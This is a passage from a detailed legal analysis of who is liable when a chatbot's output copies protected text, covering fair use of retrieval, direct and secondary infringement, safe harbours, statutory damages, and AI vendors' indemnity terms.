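The chatbot may have taken the newspaper's 220 words from a page it fetched while answering (retrieval-augmented generation) rather than from the model's weights. The usual defence of training, that it uses text to learn how language works, applies poorly to retrieval. The system fetches the flood story because somebody wants to know about the flood, which is also why people read the newspaper. In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office likewise considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the answer summarises or abridges the articles it draws on.

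A court may have to judge both the copy in the prompt and the copy in the answer. The user never sees the copy in the prompt, so the provider can compare it to the scans Google made for its book search. The copy in the answer is harder to defend, because the user may read it instead of opening the newspaper's page.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, takes a similar position in a brief it submitted on 29 October 2026 in the litigation against OpenAI. The foundation supports neither side, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). It argues that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. It also argues that merely copying a web page should not count as a "use" under copyright law, which conflicts with the publishers' attempt to hold OpenAI liable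 for acquiring their articles. Wikimedia warns that an extreme decision in either direction could threaten the open web, according to *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI* (Bonk, 2026).

Wikimedia has its own interest in this distinction. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text if they credit it and keep it under the same open licence. If reproducing the text in a chatbot's answer were fair use, the provider could ignore both conditions. Rijo notes that the brief is advocacy, not evidence, and doubts its claim that neither side has examined retrieval in depth. Judge Stein had not accepted the brief by 2 November, though it may be among the 56 he allowed on 6 November.

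OpenAI could respond by citing *Authors Guild v. Google* and pointing to its own limit on how many words it takes from one source. The comparison with Google's snippets would be convincing for a one-line quotation with a link, but much less so for several paragraphs, which could replace the page. An answer that takes only facts from the page needs no defence for its wording, however OpenAI found them. Wikimedia's argument is therefore strongest against answers that reproduce long passages.

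The fair use test for the company is the same whether the words came from the model's weights or from a web page. Copying from a web page is easier to fix before publication because the answer usually comes with links. If the copied passage is from Wikipedia, the company can publish it lawfully by meeting the licence conditions. If it is from the newspaper, the company can buy a reprint licence, quote only the lines it wants to discuss, or write its own account of the facts.

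## Working out who is liable

The newspaper has to decide whom to sue over the 220 words. The company published them, someone on its staff put them in the draft, and the provider's system supplied them. A direct infringer is liable for doing the infringing act, even without knowledge or intent. Secondary liability makes one party answer for another's infringement and requires something more, such as encouraging the infringement or profiting from it. The newspaper can sue several of these parties at once.

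### The company that published the text

The claim against the company is the simplest. Under the Copyright Act, "anyone who violates any of the exclusive rights of the copyright owner" is an infringer. The company copied the text onto its website and displayed it to the public. It did both after the chatbot had finished its answer, so the newspaper does not need to prove who made the output.

Good faith is no defence for the company, just as it was no defence for Hearst in *De Acosta v. Brown*. The provider's terms of service are no defence to the newspaper's claim either, because the newspaper never agreed to them.

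A company cannot avoid liability by automating how it writes and publishes text. If its software generates 1,000 product descriptions from a template and posts them before anybody reads them, one may contain a copied sentence that the company did not choose. But the company decided to generate the descriptions and set up the software that publishes them. A web host that only stores what its customers upload has a much better argument that somebody else made the copy.

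In the rulings on outputs so far, from the *Mother Jones* claim to the case against Suno, the defendants build or run models. It is unclear whether any court, in the US or abroad, has ruled against someone for republishing a language model's text. Copyright owners have good reason to sue developers first, because developers have more money and can change what the model returns. A small publisher that receives a complaint about one article also has good reason to take it down and settle, which leaves no judgment to cite. The lack of a precedent about chatbots should not reassure the company much, because the newspaper would rely on a rule that courts applied to publishers long before chatbots existed.

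### Employees, freelancers and clients

An employer is liable for infringement that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if no manager knew. The editor who posted the article is personally liable too, although the newspaper has little reason to pursue someone with less money than the company. Executives can also be sued. The music publishers named Anthropic's chief executive in their second suit, although Judge Lee has dismissed the claims for now, according to Law360.

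Suppose instead that the company had commissioned the article from a freelance writer, who used the chatbot without saying so. The freelancer infringed by copying the passage, and the company infringed by publishing it. If the freelancer's contract promised original work, the company may be able to recover its losses from the freelancer, but the newspaper can still collect from the company.

A client that doesn't publish the work faces less risk. If a consultant's report contains the 220 words and the client only keeps it on file, it was the consultant who made the copy. The client makes further copies if it circulates the report to its staff, though the newspaper would probably never find out. A client that sells a contractor's program takes a greater risk, because each sale distributes any copied code again.

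### Who makes the copy when a model answers

The newspaper may also want to sue the provider, which could stop the chatbot from giving the same passage to somebody else. To hold the provider directly liable, the newspaper must show that the provider's own conduct caused the copy. Lawyers call this requirement volitional conduct, although the defendant need not have wanted to infringe. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the Ninth Circuit treated the requirement as a question of causation.

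The requirement comes from a 1995 dispute over Church of Scientology texts that a critic had posted to an online discussion group. The church's publishers sued Netcom, the company that connected the group's host to the internet, because its computers had automatically copied the posts. A federal judge in California refused to hold Netcom directly liable without "some element of volition or causation".

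The leading case is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2008. Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder with hard drives on its own premises instead of in the customer's living room. The system would automatically record any programme the customer picked with a remote control. The court held that the customer made the recording. It compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier, as opposed to one whose employees make copies on request.

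Cablevision chose which channels customers could record, but the court thought that choice too remote from the copying. The court contrasted the recorder with video on demand, where the operator selects each programme in advance. It also left open whether someone who contributes enough to a copy could be directly liable for it even if another person made it.

*Fox v. Dish Network* (2014) is even more useful to an AI provider in California. Dish sold a recorder that saved the evening programmes of all four major networks once a customer switched the feature on. Dish set the start and end times and decided how long the recordings stayed available. The Ninth Circuit still thought the customer, not Dish, made the copies, although it was ruling only on a preliminary injunction.

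Other cases show what can make the operator of an automated system the direct infringer:

- In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit largely cleared a property website over photographs that came from outside sources. It left Zillow liable for 3,921 photographs that its moderators had selected and tagged to make them searchable.
- In *BWP Media v. Polyvore* (2019), users clipped pictures from the web into collages, and the website allegedly made extra copies that nobody had asked for. The Second Circuit sent the case back because those copies might be the website's own act.
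- In *Atari v. Redbubble* (2021), a trial judge in California thought that automated steps could still be volitional, because the company had designed its software to perform them for its own profit.

These rulings leave a lot of room for argument about chatbots. A chatbot user may supply neither the text nor its title, whereas someone using a recorder chooses an existing programme and someone using a photocopier brings the book.

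### The argument in Concord

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the suit over the lyrics to 499 songs, Judge Lee faces the question of whether the user or the AI company is the direct infringer. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic argues that it is the person who prompts Claude. On this view, Claude is like Cablevision's recorder, and Anthropic merely operates a machine that responds to commands.

A passage in the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) offers some support for holding users responsible. Arguing about fair use, EFF, a digital rights group, described language models as general-purpose tools and accused the publishers of ignoring the millions of users "choosing and pushing those buttons". If users deserve credit for what they create with a model, they should presumably take responsibility for what they copy with it. This reasoning works only when the user chose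 the copied part.

Using terms from *Zillow*, Concord Music Group and the other publishers answer that Anthropic selected the training material, stored it on its own servers and instigated the copying that delivered lyrics to users. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) summarised their allegations, Anthropic curated its training data partly from outside collections such as Common Crawl and The Pile, which contained many of the publishers' lyrics.

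This answer conflates the training copies with the output. Selecting the lyrics for training shows that Anthropic made the training copies, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic made the output. The Second Circuit refused to make a similar inference, from Cablevision's choice of channels to the claim that Cablevision made its customers' recordings. Anthropic also may not have picked particular songs to offer users, as a video-on-demand operator picks films, because assembling a dataset of billions of documents involves very little choice about each one.

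The publishers have a better argument, which is that Anthropic supplies the words. Cablevision's system recorded a broadcast as it arrived, after the customer had asked for it, whereas a lyric that Claude returns without searching the web comes from weights that Anthropic trained and runs. In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared a service that captured television broadcasts for its subscribers to a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card. A chatbot provider does more than that shop, because it has already built much of the material into the system that makes the copies.

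The publishers also argue that Anthropic's guardrails show that it controls Claude's output and so acts with volition, according to PayAuthors. This is one of their weaker arguments, because nearly every operator can block some material on its system. Under *Zillow*, control that comes merely from the general operation of a website does not count. The argument would also expose a provider that filters lyrics to more liability than one that filters nothing.

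Who makes the copy also affects the publishers' evidence. Their own investigators prompted Claude for all 499 songs. If the person who prompts makes the copy, the investigators made those copies on the owners' behalf, and owners cannot infringe their own copyrights. The publishers cite trial-court decisions that hold a defendant liable for supplying copies to a plaintiff's investigator. Those decisions help the publishers only if Anthropic supplied the copies, which is disputed.

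The motions in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* ask Judge Lee to decide infringement as well as fair use, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A Munich court has held the operator of an AI model responsible for lyrics in its outputs, but that ruling does not bind her.

### A requested lyric and an unrequested one

Suppose one user asks Claude for the lyrics to "American Pie" and gets them. Another asks for a new song about Buddy Holly's death, and Claude's answer includes lines from "American Pie". The publishers' original 2023 complaint gave an example much like the second.

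Anthropic has a fairly strong argument that the first user made the copy, since that user chose the work and told Claude to copy it. In *Dish*, the court treated customers as the makers of recordings even though they had not picked each programme. The publishers can reply that the user could not have made the copy without the text in the weights, and that Claude works more like video on demand than a recorder. A court could accept part of each argument and hold both the user and Anthropic directly liable, since a copy may have more than one direct cause.

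The second user chose only a subject. Anthropic's argument would make this user a direct infringer for submitting a prompt, with no way of knowing what the model would produce. The user is like a Cablevision customer who asked to record the weather forecast and got a recording of a film. The publishers object that Anthropic's rule would punish users for "infringements they never requested and could not control". That result is strange, as they say, although strict liability often falls on people who did not know they were copying. *Polyvore* also suggests that a copy nobody requested may be the operator's own act.

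Who is liable can depend on where the text came from. If a user pastes in a newspaper article and asks the chatbot to correct the spelling, the provider looks very much like the owner of a photocopier. If the chatbot's search tool picks a web page and repeats three paragraphs, the provider is in a worse position because its system chose the source. The 220 words most resemble the second user's song, because the company asked for an article about a flood and never mentioned the newspaper.

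A person who asks a chatbot for a song's lyrics and reads them at home may not have infringed, because private use is often fair use. Posting the lyrics on a website is a separate act, and the person who posts them is responsible for it. So is a company that publishes text from a chatbot.

### A company's own chatbot

Anthropic's rule becomes difficult to apply when several people contribute to the prompt. Suppose a company puts a customer-service chatbot on its website, using a model that a provider runs. A customer asks about flood insurance. The company's software adds instructions and some documents to the question, then sends everything to the model. The website displays an answer that includes a paragraph from someone else's guide.

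The customer wrote the question, the company wrote most of the prompt, and the provider's system generated the answer. If the guide was among the documents the company had loaded, the company selected the material and is the most likely direct infringer. If the wording came from the model's weights, the company can argue that it chose neither the question nor the answer. The copyright owner would reply that the company displayed the paragraph on its own site, through a system it had set up for its own business.

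Courts have not settled which view is right. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case concerned negligent misrepresentation, not copyright, but an American judge would probably also reject a company's attempt to blame its chatbot. A customer who only reads the chatbot's answer faces little risk of copyright liability.

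Programs that write their own prompts raise a similar problem. A coding agent may send a model hundreds of requests after a programmer types a single instruction. The programmer started the process but can hardly be said to have requested each function.

### Contributory liability after Cox v. Sony

If the user is the only direct infringer, the owner can still try to hold the provider secondarily liable, but must first show that users actually infringed. In March 2025 Judge Lee dismissed the secondary claims in *Concord* because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

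After the publishers amended their complaint, Judge Lee let the claims proceed in October 2025. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's guardrails had detected requests for lyrics and notified the company. Lee concluded from these allegations that "Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement by Claude users", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*. Under the test that many courts then used, a defendant was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

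That test did not last long. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), decided on 25 March, concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, record companies' agents had sent Cox 163,148 notices that people were using its subscribers' connections to share music illegally. During the period in dispute, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

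The Court ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that contributory liability reaches a company "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". An owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

1. The provider induced the infringement, which means that it actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. The file-sharing companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) did so by promoting their software as a tool for infringement.
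2. The provider's service is tailored to that infringement, which means that it is "not capable of 'substantial' or 'commercially significant' noninfringing uses". The Betamax video recorder failed this description in 1984, because people could lawfully use it to watch a programme later.

A company is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it knows about it and fails to stop it. The law professor Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the Supreme Court majority seemingly rejected the older test of knowledge and material contribution. According to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions.

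A general chatbot is not tailored to infringement, since it has many lawful uses. A provider could still be liable for inducement, but proving it would take specific evidence. A provider that advertised its chatbot as a free way to read new novels would face a serious risk of liability, as would a start-up that trained a model to recite one novelist's books and sold it for that purpose. Merely receiving complaints that a chatbot repeats a song would not make the provider contributorily liable, so Lee's reasoning about the guardrails no longer supports the claim on its own.

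The rule in *Cox* covers the "provider of a service" and makes no exception for a provider that knows more than Cox did. The Court did mention that Cox had little knowledge of what its subscribers were doing and no direct control over it. A copyright owner could also try to distinguish the case because an internet provider only carries traffic, whereas an AI provider's own system generates the text. But that difference better supports an argument that the AI provider is a direct infringer.

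Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because she thought it had not intended to help anyone infringe. But she objected to the new limit and would have left room for other common-law theories, such as aiding and abetting. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the majority may have ruled out aiding and abetting. Even under Sotomayor's approach, a copyright owner would struggle to prove that a general chatbot's provider intended to help users infringe, especially if it had installed filters.

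The publishers in *Concord* dropped both secondary claims, contributory and vicarious, less than a month after *Cox* and the night before Anthropic filed its April brief. The argument about volition now matters far more, because if Judge Lee decides that only users make the outputs, the publishers will have no infringement claim left in that suit over the lyrics Claude returned. The television companies in *Cartoon Network* took a similar risk by suing only for direct infringement, and they lost.

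### Vicarious liability

A defendant is vicariously liable if it profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the direct infringer, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), a department store chain let another company run its record counters in return for a percentage of the sales, and that company sold bootleg records. The Second Circuit held the chain liable because it could police the counters and earned money from every sale.

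*Cox* did not change this test. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected the vicarious claim because Cox received no direct financial benefit from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case.

Some AI providers are easier targets than Cox because they charge by the amount of text their models process and generate. The music publishers alleged that Anthropic "is paid every time" a user requests their lyrics, and again when its service for software developers returns them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint*, 2025). At a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, a 400-token lyric would bring in 0.6 cents. This is tiny, but it comes directly from the copying, as the department store's percentage did. A flat monthly subscription looks more like Cox's internet fee.

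The right and ability to supervise is easier to show against a company that can refuse a prompt, filter an answer or close an account. But the copyright owner still has to find a user who infringed, and a person who reads a lyric at home may have a fair use defence. An AI provider would also argue that it cannot supervise what a publisher does with an output after copying it from the chat window.

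The music publishers have nevertheless dropped their vicarious liability claim in their second suit too. Wieduwilt attributes the decision to *Cox*. But the Supreme Court did not consider vicarious liability in that case, so the ruling did not require the publishers to drop the claim. They may have preferred to concentrate on proving that Anthropic itself infringed. Another copyright owner could still bring a vicarious claim against a provider that charges by use.

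### Posts on a platform

Section 512 of the Copyright Act gives online services several safe harbours, or limits on liability. The one in section 512(c) protects a service that stores material at a user's direction. If a user posts a chatbot's article on a blogging platform, the platform need not pay damages for it, provided that it meets these conditions:

- It has registered an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints.
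- It does not know about the infringing post, or of facts that make the infringement obvious, or it removes the post promptly once it does.
- It promptly removes or blocks the post when it receives a valid notice from the owner.
- It does not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It has a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and it applies the policy reasonably.

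The safe harbour protects the platform, not the user who posted the article. A user who believes the complaint is mistaken can send a counter-notice, and the platform must then generally restore the post unless the copyright owner sues.

A platform can lose the protection of section 512(c) if it, rather than the user, decides what to post. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), volunteer moderators approved celebrity photographs before they appeared on a gossip site. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to decide whether the moderators had acted as the platform's agents. If they had, the platform might be treated as having posted the photographs itself. For the same reason, section 512(c) would not protect a company for articles its own staff publish on its website, though it could cover comments that readers post underneath.

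It is also a poor fit for a chatbot's answer. The user supplies the prompt, but the provider's system generates the copied text. A provider could argue that it stores the conversation because the user wants to keep it, which might cover the copy saved in the user's chat history. That argument would be much harder to apply to generating the answer.

The notice procedure does not fit well either. A copyright owner can ask a platform to remove a post at a particular address, but deleting one conversation does not change the model's weights, and the model may return the same passage to the next person who asks. The provider could filter out the passage, but section 512(c) was written for stored files.

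The other safe harbours in section 512 are no better suited to AI output. The one for transmission covers material that somebody else chose and that the service passes on without changing its content. The one for search tools covers links to infringing pages, so it might protect the link beneath a chatbot's answer, but not three paragraphs that the chatbot copied from the page.

Sotomayor warned in *Cox* that the majority had made the section 512 safe harbour obsolete for internet providers, which no longer need to cut off repeat infringers to avoid contributory liability. The majority replied that section 512 only creates defences and does not make anybody liable. Platforms still have a reason to comply with the safe harbour's conditions, because copyright owners can also bring direct and vicarious claims. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service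 Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most service providers to keep complying for the extra protection.

### Four common cases

The table assumes that the copied text is protected and that publishing it is not fair use.

| Case | User or publisher | AI provider | Other party | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user requests a lyric and publishes it | Directly liable for publishing; may also have made the output | May have made the output; contributory liability unlikely | None | The user's liability for publishing is settled; who made the output is not |
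| A company requests a new article, receives copied text and publishes it | The company is directly liable despite its ignorance | Has a weaker argument that the user made the output | A freelancer who copied the text into the draft is also liable | The company's liability is settled in principle; the provider's is open |
| A company's chatbot gives a customer copied text | The customer has little exposure from reading it | May have made the output | The company is probably liable if it loaded the source; otherwise the answer is unclear | Mostly open |
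| A user posts copied output on a platform | Directly liable for the post | Same dispute over the output as in the first two cases | The platform owes no damages if it meets the conditions of section 512(c) | Largely settled for the user and the platform; open for the provider |

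## Calculating the damages and finding who reimburses them

If the company loses, section 504 of the Copyright Act lets the newspaper choose between actual damages plus any additional profits from the infringement, and statutory damages, which the court sets within fixed limits (U.S. Code, *Remedies for infringement*, 2025). Actual damages for 220 words on a company website may be a few hundred dollars. Statutory damages can reach $150,000, and the company may also owe the newspaper's legal fees. The newspaper can choose statutory damages only if it registered its article with the Copyright Office in time.

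### Actual damages and profits

The newspaper's actual damages are usually the fee the company would have paid for permission. If the newspaper charges $400 to reprint a 600-word story, its actual damages for that story would usually be $400. It can also claim the company's profits, but only has to prove gross revenue. The company then has to prove its expenses and how much of the revenue came from something other than the copied text.

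If the company's 900-word article earned $300 from advertising, a court might attribute $47 of that to the 140 protected words, which make up about 16 per cent of the article. The newspaper would get at most about $447, because the statute bars it from counting the same money twice.

To claim the company's profits, the newspaper must connect the revenue it cites to the infringement; the company's total revenue is not enough. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), a designer whose eyewear had appeared in a Gap advertisement without permission cited Gap's revenue of more than a billion dollars. The Second Circuit let him seek a reasonable licence fee but rejected his claim to profits because he had not connected that revenue to the advertisement.

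### Statutory damages for each work

Statutory damages require no proof of loss. The chapter *Statutory Damages* gives the current range as $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves the infringement was innocent.

The court makes one award of statutory damages for each work copied, however many copies the company publishes. If the company puts one copied paragraph into 1,000 product descriptions, it owes one award. If 40 of those descriptions each copy a different work, it owes 40 awards, which total $30,000 at the ordinary minimum of $750 each. Developers fear these suits more than publishers do because the total grows with the number of works. For the 499 songs in *Concord v. Anthropic*, the possible total runs from about $374,000 to almost $75 million.

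Courts disagree about what counts as one work. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work, so in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010) the Second Circuit counted two albums containing 20 songs as two works. The musicians received a total of $2,400 and no legal fees. The Ninth Circuit instead considers whether each part has its own economic value, which helps owners whose articles or photographs sell separately.

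### Late registration

Copyright exists from the moment a reporter writes a story down, but an American owner must register the work before suing. In *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019), a dispute over news articles, the Supreme Court held that the owner cannot sue until the Copyright Office has acted on the application.

Under section 412, the owner of a published work cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees for an infringement that began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication. A newspaper that publishes a story on 1 March and registers it on 20 May keeps every remedy, even against a company that copied the story on 5 March. If the newspaper registers in September, it can recover only its actual damages and the company's profits from the infringement.

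Large publishers routinely register their copyrights, but bloggers, forum posters and many open-source programmers rarely do. The owner of the 40-line GPL function might therefore recover very little for code that anyone could download free.

The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal within the Copyright Office, can still award up to $7,500 for a work that its owner registered too late for statutory damages in court. The company can refuse to take part, and the owner then has to go to court under the ordinary rules.

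### Whether the company can plead innocence

To qualify for the $200 minimum, the company must prove that it neither knew nor had reason to believe it was infringing. Even then, the judge may decline to reduce the award.

A copyright notice can defeat a claim of innocent infringement. Under section 401(d), a court gives no weight to that claim if the defendant had access to published copies that carried a proper notice. In the most useful case, *Maverick v. Harper* (2010), the Fifth Circuit applied section 402(d), the matching rule for sound recordings. Whitney Harper had downloaded songs as a teenager from a file-sharing network where the files carried no notices. The court held that she had access to the notices on CDs in shops, so she owed at least $750 for each of 37 songs.

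The Supreme Court declined to hear Harper's appeal. Justice Alito dissented because he saw a strong argument that the rule does not apply to downloaded files, because their users never handle an object with a notice on it.

Under the Fifth Circuit's reading, a notice at the foot of the newspaper's web pages could defeat the company's claim of innocent infringement. But the company has a better excuse than Harper, who knew which songs she was taking and could have looked at the CDs, whereas nobody at the company knew there was an article to look up. Alito's reading seems fairer for text that reaches a publisher through a chatbot.

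The company would still have to show that it had no reason to suspect copying, and the provider's terms may make that harder. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that generated code may be subject to other people's licences. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) tell users to evaluate an output before they share it. An editor who searched for distinctive phrases and found nothing can show a lack of suspicion much more easily than a company that posted 1,000 descriptions unread. No court appears to have ruled on this plea in a case where a language model generated the text.

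Arguing that the infringement was innocent is hardly worthwhile for a single article, because innocence lowers the minimum award by only $550, but it matters more when many works are infringed. In a 2023 decision in a later appeal of *VHT v. Zillow*, the Ninth Circuit upheld awards of $200 each for 388 photographs that Zillow had infringed innocently and $800 each for 2,312 others. At the higher rate, the 388 photographs would have cost Zillow $310,400 instead of $77,600.

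### Three outcomes for the 220 words

The table assumes that the newspaper wins and that its lawyers spend 100 hours at $400 an hour.

| Situation | Damages | Newspaper's legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper registered too late | About $447 at most | The newspaper bears them |
| It registered in time, and the company was innocent | $200 to $30,000, probably near the bottom | Up to $40,000, if the judge allows them |
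| It registered in time, and the company kept the article up after a complaint | Up to $150,000 if the court finds wilfulness | Up to $40,000, and the judge is likelier to allow them |

Judges often set statutory damages at a small multiple of the unpaid licence fee, so a company that was careless but not wilful might well owe $1,200 to $2,000. In most versions of this case, the legal fees would therefore exceed the damages.

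Section 505 lets the judge award attorney's fees to whichever side wins. The Supreme Court held in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2016) that judges should give substantial weight to whether the losing side's position was reasonable. A company that removed the article at once and offered to pay for a licence has a fair argument against paying the newspaper's attorney's fees.

A complaint changes the third case because the company can no longer say that it did not know. Wilfulness covers knowing infringement and reckless disregard of the owner's rights. It does not cover a company that keeps an article online because it reasonably believes, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, that its use is fair. A complaint also does not make up for a late registration. Appeals courts on both coasts have held that infringement continuing after registration is still treated as having begun before it, so the newspaper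 in the first row would not gain statutory damages merely because the company kept infringing after a complaint.

### Injunctions

Under section 502, a court can order the company to stop infringing. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the copyright owner must first show, among other things, that money would not make up for the harm.

An order to delete a web article costs the company almost nothing, but a similar order against a printed book or a program on sale could be the most expensive part of the case. Section 503 lets the court dispose of infringing copies. According to a note in the U.S. Code (2001), the judge may have them sold or handed to the plaintiff if destroying them would be wasteful. The copyright owner's late registration does not protect the company from any of this. The company with the 40 lines of GPL code should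 worry less about damages than about having to stop selling its time-tracking program while a programmer replaces the function.

### Which customers the vendors protect

The company may be able to pass some of these costs to the provider. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic each promise to defend certain business customers against copyright claims and to pay the resulting damages. None extends the promise to users of its free consumer chatbot.

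OpenAI's service terms, updated on 13 November 2026, provide an indemnity for outputs to customers of its API (the interface through which software calls the model) and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. ChatGPT Business appears in the same section, but the definition of indemnified customers omits it. This gap matters to small publishers, which are more likely to have a Business account than an Enterprise one. A publisher with a Business account would be safer asking OpenAI to confirm in writing whether it is covered before relying on the indemnity.

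Microsoft calls its promise the Customer Copyright Commitment and sets out the conditions in *For Online Services*. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), the definition of a covered product has included eligible Azure OpenAI models and "any Copilot" since August. The commitment excluded free and consumer products when Microsoft announced it in 2023. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), GitHub Copilot has had its own terms since 5 March 2026, so programmers need to read those separately.

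Google's published list of indemnified services includes Gemini in Workspace and generally available Gemini models on its cloud platform. The clause quoted in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* limits the indemnity to paid use, which excludes credits and free tiers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise cover only paid use and exclude the consumer version of Claude.

| Vendor | Claims about training | Claims about outputs |
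|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covers claims that the service infringes, without naming training data | Covered |
| Microsoft | Covers claims over using a Copilot, without naming training data | Covered |
| Google | Covered by a separate promise | Covered |
| Anthropic | Covered by name | Covered |

Only the last column matters for the company that published the 220 words, because a newspaper suing over a published article does not need to challenge the model's training.

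### What voids the promise

| What the customer did | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off or ignored filters | Void | Void | Void | Not listed, but a breach of the terms can void cover |
| Edited the output | Void | Void if the customer should have known the edit was likely to infringe | Only unmodified output is covered | Void so far as the claim arises from the edit |
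| Knew, or should have known, that the output infringed | Void | Void | Void | Void |
| Pasted in text it had no right to use | Void | Void | Void if the text served to customise the model | Void so far as the claim arises from that text |

The exclusion in the third row already applies to prompts meant to copy, because a user who asks for the newspaper's article word for word should know that the output will reproduce it. Google also withdraws cover from a customer who keeps using an output after the copyright owner complains, so the company in the worst row of the damages table would probably have to pay the whole sum itself.

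The row on editing matters most because a careful publisher edits everything. OpenAI's indemnity "does not apply where" the output was modified. On a literal reading, correcting a comma in the first paragraph would remove cover for 220 untouched words further down. Anthropic's exclusion applies only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the customer's changes, so the same correction would not affect cover for those words. An arbitrator might well read OpenAI's clause more generously, because an indemnity for publishing text is worth little if nobody may edit the text. The company should still keep the original output to prove that the disputed words came from the model unchanged.

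OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude some combinations of the output with other products or content. Generated code nearly always becomes part of a larger program. Under Anthropic's wording, a claim that the 40 lines copy a library should still be covered, because those lines would infringe on their own. A demand that the company release its entire program under the GPL arises from combining those lines with the rest of the program, so Anthropic might not cover it.

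Coverage is also weak for text from the web. OpenAI excludes outputs that come from the content of a "Third Party Offering", which may include a fetched newspaper page. Google's list, by contrast, includes its tools for answering from search results. Microsoft sells similar tools called Web IQ, but SAMexpert reports that customers may show no more than 200 characters from any one source and must pay any publisher's licence fees themselves. The newspaper's 220 words would run to more than 1,000 characters.

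Microsoft asks its customers for the most preparation. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires a company that builds its own writing tool on the Azure OpenAI Service to switch on the filter for protected text, instruct the model not to infringe, test the tool for copied output and keep the test report. If a claim arrives, the company must show that it did all this. Customers of Copilots with fixed safety systems have none of these duties.

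### What the customer promises in return

Anthropic's business customers must also defend Anthropic against claims over their prompts and over uses that break its policies. If an employee pastes the newspaper's article into Claude and the newspaper sues Anthropic, the employer may have to pay for Anthropic's defence.

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the customer indemnifies OpenAI for claims over "Customer Content", which includes both prompts and outputs. For claims over outputs, OpenAI instead indemnifies customers who qualify for its output indemnity and have not voided it. Microsoft's approach is simpler because customers who meet its conditions no longer have to defend Microsoft against claims over the output.

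Individual accounts have the worst terms. OpenAI's terms for individuals put the use of outputs at the user's "sole risk" and cap OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the past year's fees. They also require any business that uses the service to indemnify OpenAI. An employee who drafts the flood article on a personal account may therefore leave the employer without indemnity and possibly owing money to OpenAI.

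### Why an indemnity moves the cost but not the liability

The newspaper can still sue the company, and the company will owe any damages the court awards. If the provider refuses to pay, the company must pay the newspaper itself and then seek reimbursement from the provider, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms require it to do through arbitration.

An indemnity also covers only part of the loss. Anthropic promises to defend the customer and pay the judgment or an approved settlement, but not to pay for pulping a print run or for sales a company loses while its program is off the market. An indemnified customer must still obey any injunction against it.

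The provider usually controls the defence, and its interests may differ from the customer's. The customer might prefer to settle for $1,500, while the provider might prefer to fight for a helpful precedent. Anthropic's customers can reject a settlement that makes them admit wrongdoing, but they cannot insist on a cheap one. In *Concord*, Anthropic argues that whoever prompts Claude makes the copy. If that argument wins, more of its customers will be direct infringers, and Anthropic has promised to indemnify many of them.

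Insurance may cover some of the losses that nobody else reimburses. A media liability policy typically covers copyright claims over published content. An ordinary business liability policy usually covers copying only in the company's own advertisements, and often excludes publishers altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. A company should look for such a clause at renewal, and check the deductible, which could easily exceed the damages for one article.

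### When a claim arrives

1. Preserve the records. Staff should save the published page before anyone changes it, along with the records of how they made it, and suspend automatic deletion. They should also keep a copy of the vendor's terms from the date of the output, because vendors revise them.
2. Compare the texts. The company should ask the newspaper for the full article and for its registration number and date, which decide whether statutory damages are possible. It should then work out how many of the matching words the newspaper actually owns.
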